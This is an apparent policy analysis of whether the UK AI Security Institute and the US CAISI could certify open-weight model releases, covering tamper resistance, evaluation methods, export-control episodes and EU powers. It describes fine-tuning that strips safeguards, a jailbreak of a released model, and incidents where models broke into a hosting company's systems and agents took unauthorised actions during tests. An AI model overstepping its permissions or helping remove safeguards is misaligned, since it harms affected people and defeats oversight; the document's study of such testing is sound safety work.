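# Whether AI safety and security institutes can certify model releases

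## The institutes and what certifying a model release means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They report their findings to governments and to the companies that built the models, and the companies decide whether to release them. Some researchers and members of Parliament want a firmer check on developers that plan to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Once the weights are published, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Under some proposals, the developer would first have to show that the model's safeguards survive such changes, and someone would have to judge the evidence. AISI and CAISI are obvious candidates because they already do the most similar work.

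### The two institutes

According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), British ministers launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to succeed the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which had been at work since April. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is still a directorate of that department, so it is part of the civil service and not a separate agency.

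The AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, which was risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that free speech and bias were for others to deal with. This account slightly overstates the continuity, because the founding paper had put bias, discrimination and effects on democracy among the first subjects for evaluation, and by early 2024 AISI staff were measuring whether a chatbot gave poorer teenagers different career advice. Still, the security risks Kyle emphasised are the ones people now want proof about before a model's weights are made public.

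According to the online entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency of the Commerce Department. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that by the end of that year they had jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI. Carvao (2025), commenting the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

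CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some agencies have yet to follow the order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By 30 September NIST's general page on the technology was titled *Super intelligence*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation still appears on NIST's own page. The center's duties have hardly changed. The current list matches almost word for word the one reported in June 2025 by SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, but it uses "SI" in place of "AI" and refers less often to one NIST laboratory.

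Other governments have set up similar institutes. A network founded in 2024 links institutes in ten jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. The new name drops "safety" and adds "measurement", and the British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

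### Why publishing weights is different

Most people use leading AI models through a developer's servers. The weights stay with the company, which can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights and gives up this control. Copies spread to machines the developer doesn't know about, and its later decisions don't affect them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) treats this loss of control as the starting point for any policy on open-weight models.

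Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a second program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave that program out. Others are built into the weights, as when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or keeps dangerous material out of its training data. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, can undo both kinds of built-in protection. An attacker collects examples of the wanted behaviour, say several hundred dangerous questions with helpful answers, and trains the model on them, which gradually shifts the weights towards answers of that sort. The attacker can also use fine-tuning to teach the model what the developer left out.

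None of this takes a large laboratory. The NTIA, a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, judged that stripping safety features this way needs far less money and knowledge than training a new model. Removal sometimes takes minutes, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, which describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked an open-weight Chinese model, stripped of its guardrails, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. (Whether the answer would have worked is a separate matter, and one that a serious evaluation has to settle.)

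Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights. Developers have ways to increase it, but the results so far are mixed. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. Open-weight models are also becoming more capable. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

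If nobody can recall a model, any check has to come before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stricter conditions on more capable models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in national policy, including weak safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of safety evidence before release. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) discusses how a US licensing regime for weights should protect free speech.

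These proposals need a test in which the examiners first try to strip the model's guardrails themselves. A common objection is that government checks are pointless because criminals will use the model without its guardrails. The objection is sound if the government tests only the model as shipped, but it has much less force against this kind of test.

### Five different acts

Suppose that a company, Larch, wants to publish the weights of a model, Larch-3. Larch has trained the model to refuse help with growing dangerous pathogens. (The company, the model and all the figures about them are invented.)

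Larch first gives a government institute access to Larch-3 before the public has it, which is called pre-deployment access. The institute's staff fine-tune a copy for three weeks and then ask it 300 laboratory questions. The fine-tuned copy gives useful answers to 31% of them, compared with 4% for the original model. The staff record the results and their methods. This is an **evaluation**, a test that reports what a model did under stated conditions and gives no verdict on release.

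Evaluations vary widely in depth, so a report that "the institute evaluated Larch-3" doesn't show how thoroughly the model was tested. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers. Automated question sets take a few days to run, cover many subjects and support only weak conclusions. A standard evaluation adds some manual probing and takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier can take several weeks and may involve teams of experts trying to break the model, or human uplift studies, which compare how people manage a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search.

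Next the institute's staff tell Larch that they find 31% worrying and that the company should remove more virology from the training data before it publishes anything. This is **advice**, which Larch can ignore. Governments also take advice, and AISI gives a lot of it. At the end of November 2026, for example, its directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

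Larch follows the advice and retrains the model, and the altered copy now scores 8%. If a responsible body has already published a requirement, for instance that a model must stay below 10% on this test after this much tampering, it can compare the result with the requirement and sign a statement that Larch-3 meets it. That statement is a **certification**. Unlike an evaluation, it needs a pass mark, which somebody has to choose, and a signature, which makes the signatory answerable if the statement turns out to be wrong. Choosing the pass mark is partly a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and better measurement will not settle that.

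Larch could still publish without the certificate unless a law forbade it. Under **licensing**, it is unlawful to release the model without an authority's permission. The authority may ask for a certificate and still refuse permission, perhaps because Larch has a poor security record, or it may grant permission with conditions. The same organisation can be both the certifier and the licensing authority.

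**Accreditation** concerns the people doing the testing. Before anyone relies on the 8%, an outside body inspects the methods, records and staff of the laboratory that produced it, and formally finds the laboratory competent to do such work. The body makes no finding about Larch-3. Britain's national body for this is the UK Accreditation Service, and NIST runs an accreditation programme for laboratories. Everyday usage blurs the difference between accreditation and certification. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the UK Accreditation Service could "certify" private firms that test AI models, to requirements that AISI would help to write. The firms would in fact be accredited, and they, not AISI, might then certify models.

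A certificate can also become necessary even if no law requires it. If the large websites that host model files refused to carry uncertified models, or insurers refused to cover them, Larch would need the certificate in practice. Gatekeeping means holding a decision that a release depends on, whether by law or through this sort of pressure, so an institute could become a gatekeeper without a vote in Parliament or Congress.

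### What the certificate would have to contain

A careful body could not sign the statement "Larch-3 is safe." A usable certificate would need at least five specific details, and if any were missing, readers could assume something more reassuring than the tests support.

The certifier has to name the safeguard it tested, whether trained refusals, filtered training data or something else, and the exact file of weights that contains it. This is because Larch will probably release several versions, and a smaller version, or one that Larch has fine-tuned for a customer, may behave differently under attack.

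The certifier has to name the harm, because resistance to misuse in virology is weak evidence of resistance to misuse in cyber-attacks. AISI found in its early work that performance varied greatly even between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area did not predict low scores in the others. The certifier also has to give a point of comparison, because the same score of 8% could describe a model that adds nothing to what a web search offers or one that helps a beginner through the difficult steps.

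The attack budget is the data, computing power, skill and time that the test allows to someone trying to remove the safeguards. Without it, the result means very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of current models about half the time. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7%. A certifier who allowed one attempt could then report that the safeguard held 93% of the time, while one who allowed fifty would see the same model's safeguard fail in about 97% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn, which makes matters worse for the defender. Someone with the weights on their own machine can also keep trying without any company noticing. A budget for fine-tuning would be something like 10,000 training examples, 500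 hours on one high-end chip, and two experienced engineers for three weeks.

A certificate needs to state which questions the examiners asked, who marked the answers, how sure they are of the score, and how much computing power the model used while working on each answer. Larch-3's 8% amounts to 24 useful answers out of 300. If the 300 questions are a sample of all those an attacker might ask, the usual 95% margin runs from about 5% to about 12%, so Larch-3's true rate could be above the 10% limit. The certifier would have to decide beforehand whether just the score or the whole margin must be below that limit. Computing power matters because AISI showed in 2026 that raising the usual cap on it changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

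A certificate covers only the attacks that people knew about when they ran the tests. AISI lists the discovery of new ways round safeguards among its reasons for testing a model again, and such discoveries keep coming. In February 2026 its staff published an automated technique that breaks the best-defended systems. With a closed model, the certificate lapses and the developer repairs the model or takes it down. With Larch-3, the certifier can withdraw its signature, which may matter to the websites hosting the file and to Larch's next application, but the copies stay where they are. A certificate for open weights is therefore partly a forecast that, for some stated period, nobody will find a cheap attack that the examiners missed. That forecast is much harder to defend than a report of test results.

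### What the institutes say their job is

AISI has disclaimed the certifier's role since it opened. Its founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, repeated all of this in its February 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It also called itself "a secondary check", offered developers feedback with no warranty of accuracy, and admitted that it could not evaluate every released model. Those terms suit an adviser but not a certifier, because nobody could rely on a certificate whose issuer did not vouch for its accuracy.

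In October 2024 the institute also gave a scientific reason. *Early lessons*, written by its staff, described the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification in the broad sense of confident assurance that a system is safe. A certificate limited to one safeguard, one harm and a fixed attack budget would require much less, and the staff's remark does not settle whether the science could support it.

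AISI took a similar position in its most recent statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It wants to work with them on good practice that could later feed into formal technical standards. Certifiers check against such standards, so AISI may end up helping to write the criteria for certification while declining to certify models itself. The parliamentary committee accepts that AISI is not a regulator but regards this as a problem, because voluntary cooperation guarantees no action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

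CAISI has been less explicit about the limits of its role, but its mission page does not list approving, certifying or refusing releases among its duties. NIST describes CAISI there as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. CAISI helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour, coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies, and represents US interests abroad. The White House has shown no wish to add approval powers to these duties. Its June 2026 executive order on early access to powerful models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting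 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out any reading of it as a licensing or clearance requirement, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Both institutes test open-weight models. CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and in July the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. These evaluations inform governments about what a model can do, but no release depends on the results.

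### The argument against the institutes as certifiers

The case against giving them the job can be set out in steps.

1. A certifier needs **authority**: someone entitled to do so must have given it the task, and its verdict must have consequences.
2. It needs **assured access** to each model before release, on terms that let it attack the safeguards properly.
3. It needs **valid tests**, whose results are a fair guide to what real attackers could achieve.
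4. It needs **capacity**: enough people, money, computing power and time to deal with every model that requires a certificate.
5. It needs **developers' cooperation**, since they know their models best and can make an examiner's work easy or miserable.
6. It needs **independence**, both from the companies it judges and from any aim of its own government that might bend the verdict.
7. AISI and CAISI each lack at least one of these things.
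8. Therefore neither AISI nor CAISI can certify model releases.

The conclusion follows if premises 1 to 6 are strict requirements, but it is not obvious that they all are. Voluntary certification needs no statute, only enough reputation that buyers and hosting sites care about the signature, so how much authority a certifier needs depends on the kind of certificate. Authority and cooperation can also partly substitute for each other, since an institute has less need of legal power to demand a model when the company is willing to provide it. Capacity is a matter of degree, because covering five models a year would take far less work than covering every upload. Valid tests seem the hardest requirement to relax, because a certifier with every legal power and a bad test would still be signing statements that nobody should believe.

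Premise 7 is a claim about the present, and most of the evidence for it describes conditions at a particular time. AISI said in 2024 that it did not "currently" have the capacity to test every model, and that the science was "too nascent". Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and that changing this would take legislation, which Parliament could pass. Such facts show that the institutes cannot certify releases now, but showing that they never could would require identifying an obstacle that money, law and research cannot remove.

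One possible reason that institutes could not certify open-weight models is that attackers have unlimited time. Examiners stop after three weeks, so no finite test can prove that a published model's safeguards will hold forever. This rules out a certificate with no stated budget or period, but not a limited one. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning may always defeat the safeguards cheaply, whatever developers try. If so, every capable open-weight model would fail an honest test. The certifier would be doing its job by refusing certificates, though developers and the many people who rely on open models would have reason to complain.

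## Whether the institutes have legal authority over releases

Authority over a release can mean any of three powers. A body might be able to compel a test, so that a developer breaks the law by withholding its model. It might be able to delay the release until the test result is known. Or it might be able to act after the release, by fining the developer or ordering the model's withdrawal. A body can have one of these powers without having the others. For example, a food inspector can usually enter a restaurant kitchen unannounced and can have the restaurant closed, but a chef doesn't need the inspector's approval before serving a new dish.

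The power to act after a release is weakest for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw a model reaches only the company and perhaps the large hosting sites. A fine may still deter the next developer.

In December 2026 neither AISI nor CAISI held any of the three powers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the European Union's AI Office held some of them.

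| Body | Compel a test | Make release wait | Punish or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | No | No | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | No | By demanding an export licence, on disputed legal grounds | Yes, for breaches of export rules |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, under certain conditions | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

### Britain's promised law

No Act of Parliament created AISI or gave its staff any powers, so a developer can legally refuse to share a model, or share it and ignore the findings. Some leading companies cooperate anyway. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). All three keep the weights of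 their best models private. Narayan did not list the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

Ministers have been promising legislation for more than two years. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, the government said only that it would seek "appropriate legislation" and named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, said that a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body outside the department. Such a law would have given somebody the power, or nearly the power, to compel a test, but no bill had appeared by the end of 2025.

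On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms appear. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the complaint behind the proposal, which is that AISI has excellent technical staff but depends on companies' goodwill and has no link to any regulator that could act on its findings.

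OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In AISI's own tests at the end of that month, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, some involving real people and systems outside the test. After these incidents, Narayan told Reuters in early August that the government would consider a law requiring tests before deployment if one became useful, but that ministers should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Narayan did not rule out legislation, but as eWeek noted, the government had made no commitments.

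In September the House of Commons committee that had listed the gaps in national policy called for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech his office published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that included independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. On that timetable, a British power over releases probably won't exist before the G20 talks end.

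eWeek points out that a government willing to pass a testing law would still have to define whether the test covers the bare model or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and internet access. For open-weight models, the law would also have to cover copies that the examiners have altered themselves. Otherwise, a developer could comply fully by submitting only the unaltered model.

### The American order of June 2026

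The main American text is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that a few last-minute calls stopped an earlier draft in May, after the White House had invited the heads of five large AI companies to the signing. That draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority. The White House was worried about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

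The order published in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help the government choose those partners. The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, is on the list of offices to consult only because the final version added the Commerce Department, which the May draft had left out.

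The NSA's designation decides only which models the government would like to see early. A developer whose model crosses the classified threshold can still refuse early access, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage. The law firm Ropes & Gray therefore overstates the NSA's power when it calls the agency a "gatekeeper." The firm also notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check on errors, which is a fair criticism of the designation process.

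The review also falls short of what a certifier of open weights would need. The classified tests measure hacking, so they could miss a model like Larch-3, whose danger lies in virology. The government can have at most thirty days, with no minimum. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. The clause includes the word "publication", so it plainly covers weights.

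The clause governs only how to read that one section of the order. A later section preserves any authority that other laws already give to a department, and the Commerce Department had authority under one such law.

### Who stopped the June releases

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for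 everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one that covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

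Both grounds are doubtful. The second applies only to named countries, but the letter also covered Canadians. Both also require an export, and a person who types questions into a hosted model never receives the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that some members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

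CAISI's role is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments, and named CAISI. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing does not quote him as saying that CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before Lutnick signed. Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it.

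After the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, but if it is accurate, CAISI thought well even of the original safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. That makes it hard to argue that CAISI's measurements decided the outcome. Lutnick made the decision, and no published rule tied it to any test result.

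OpenAI received a request instead of a letter. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI complied and at first gave access to about 20 customers, AP (2026) reported on 26 June. The company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. In July, however, a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not provide approvals for releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

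The official may have been right in the strict legal sense, since OpenAI could have refused. But it would have been refusing two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor to switch off its best models. Kessler connected the two when a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined to come forward. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In practice, Commerce and the White House act as gatekeepers, and CAISI is one of the offices they can consult.

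Both episodes concerned closed models, and the method depends on the developer keeping the model closed. Anthropic could obey within hours because it ran the servers. If Larch had published the weights of Larch-3 on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have come too late, because other people could already have downloaded them.

Before an open-weight model is published, the law might favour the government more than it did with Fable 5. Handing someone the weights transfers the technology itself, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, accepts in a footnote that access to weights is probably a controlled release. It also points to an exception for widely disseminated software, so a letter sent the day before publication might hold up in court, but one sent a week later would probably fail. Khawam likewise argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only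 at the right chokepoints. The bureau would therefore have to know about the model in advance. A pre-release test would give it that notice, but nobody in the United States has to submit to one.

### The August framework and open models

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary tests were final but gave no details, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. On 4 August, the government showed the framework only to companies. It had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings.

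Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either of the last two criteria. The framework also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. A mix of officials carries out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials told companies at a meeting that open models might be added later, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

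There are arguments for excluding open-weight models, even though a check before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the government wanted to help American companies compete with China, where several leading developers publish their weights. The framework also relies on developers' cooperation, which Chinese laboratories were unlikely to offer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two families of Chinese models.

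The third argument is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by some months, so a government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities will learn more from closed models. This is the best of the three arguments, but it justifies excluding open-weight models only from an early-warning programme. A certifier needs to know whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive tampering, and testing another developer's closed model cannot show that.

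The exclusion does not stop an American developer of open models from seeking a test. CAISI can still make voluntary agreements, and Larch could ask for one. But Larch would get no designation or review period, and no one would have promised to respect any official finding. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). That may bring CAISI closer to the people who decide, but it does not give CAISI the authority to decide.

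### What Congress could add

Several proposals in Washington would make testing compulsory or move it to a civilian body. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models into a civilian-led federal framework. The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, though its main concern is discrimination. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

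A compulsory test can still leave the release decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. It concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. This default is tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can still fix problems found after release. Once open weights are published, other people have copies, so a law that covered them would need to delay publication until the examiners finish. That would let a slow or understaffed institute hold up a company indefinitely, and developers would reasonably want a court or a minister to be able to end the wait.

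Congress would almost certainly have to create such a power. In a discussion on Lawfare, legal scholars considered why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise argue that the authority must come from Congress. They add that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, an official block on expression before it happens, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. Courts could therefore still find the power unlawful even if a statute established who holds it. Narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would improve the statute's chances of surviving a legal challenge.

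### What the EU's AI Office can do

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), with a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 88 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, as part of a batch of rules that ITPro reported on that week. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

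The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, run adversarial tests, record the results and reduce the risks. Article 53 exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act doesn't specify whether the adversarial tests must include fine-tuning.

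The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can use these powers when the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101, including for refusing access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

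The AI Office has much more power than AISI or CAISI, but it does not approve releases in advance. Larch could publish Larch-3 in Europe as soon as it had met its own duties. A recall order after that would have little effect because the weights would already have spread. The threat of a fine is more useful because Larch could still be fined at that point, and it knows this when it decides how carefully to test.

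### Whether a certifier needs these powers

A voluntary certificate needs no statute. British ministers created AISI without one, and they could ask it to issue certificates in the same way. AISI's verdicts would still need to have consequences, but people outside AISI can provide those.

Buyers are the most familiar source of pressure to seek certification. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) cites FedRAMP, a US programme that gives a cloud service a security authorisation which federal agencies can reuse. Companies seek it because they want government contracts. NIST's validation of cryptographic products likewise gets much of its force from federal purchasing rules. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover businesses that build on uncertified models. Ropes & Gray expects even the voluntary American review to become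 a standard of care if enough companies take part, with informal pressure on those that stay out.

Another authority could also give a certificate legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security could promise not to restrict a model that held a CAISI certificate, or the AI Office could appoint outside experts and act on their findings. Rasser treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings as separate problems, and wants Congress to solve both, with CAISI as the technical core of a new agency. The events of June 2026 are good evidence for this distinction. The government had an evaluator and a doubtful power to act, but no rule connected them. A certificate would have helped Anthropic that month only if Lutnick had been required to consider it.

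Market pressure affects developers of open-weight models less than it affects cloud companies. A cloud company that fails a FedRAMP assessment loses customers, while a developer that gives its weights away may have few paying customers to lose. Still, training a highly capable model is expensive, so most of the developers who matter are companies with investors and commercial ambitions. They want banks, hospitals and governments to build on their models, and a certificate could help with that. Market pressure has little effect on hobbyists who upload altered copies, or on a developer whose government funds it and wants the model to spread.

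Even with better incentives, Larch could decline to apply to a voluntary scheme if it expected Larch-3 to fail. Buyers could not then tell whether the uncertified model had poor safeguards or Larch had just disliked the paperwork. A legal duty to take the test would remove that doubt. A regulator or minister could impose the duty while an institute did the testing.

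## Access to models before release

A developer that agrees to a test can let the examiners type questions into the model or give them its weights, and the two kinds of access support very different conclusions. A certifier also needs reliable access to every model that requires a certificate, early enough for the result to matter. AISI and CAISI have tested many closed models before release, but only because the companies chose to let them.

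### Four grades of access

| Grade | What the examiners can do | What they can learn about Larch-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send questions and read answers, as a customer does | Whether clever wording gets past the safeguards |
| Use with safeguards reduced | The same, with filters off or on a copy that Larch has not trained to refuse | What the model can do when it isn't refusing |
| Permission to fine-tune | Send training examples to Larch, whose servers train a copy for the examiners to question | Whether the safeguards fail under the kinds of training that Larch allows |
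| The weights | Run, train and edit the model on their own machines | Whether the safeguards survive what a real attacker could do |

Researchers often use a coarser scale. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call the first two grades "black-box" access, because examiners see only the model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access is full access, including fine-tuning.

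Larch wants examiners to certify how hard it is to remove its model's refusals. Testing this kind of tamper resistance requires changing the weights. If Larch supplied a copy without refusals, the examiners could immediately measure what an attacker would have after removing them, but they would not learn how hard the removal was.

The substitute is even less useful when the main safeguard is filtered training data. Suppose the retrained Larch-3, which no longer refuses, gives useful answers to 5% of the laboratory questions, and three weeks of fine-tuning on virology texts raises this to the 8% in the earlier example. Only examiners who can train the model would find this three-point increase. With a poorer filter, the increase might be 30 points.

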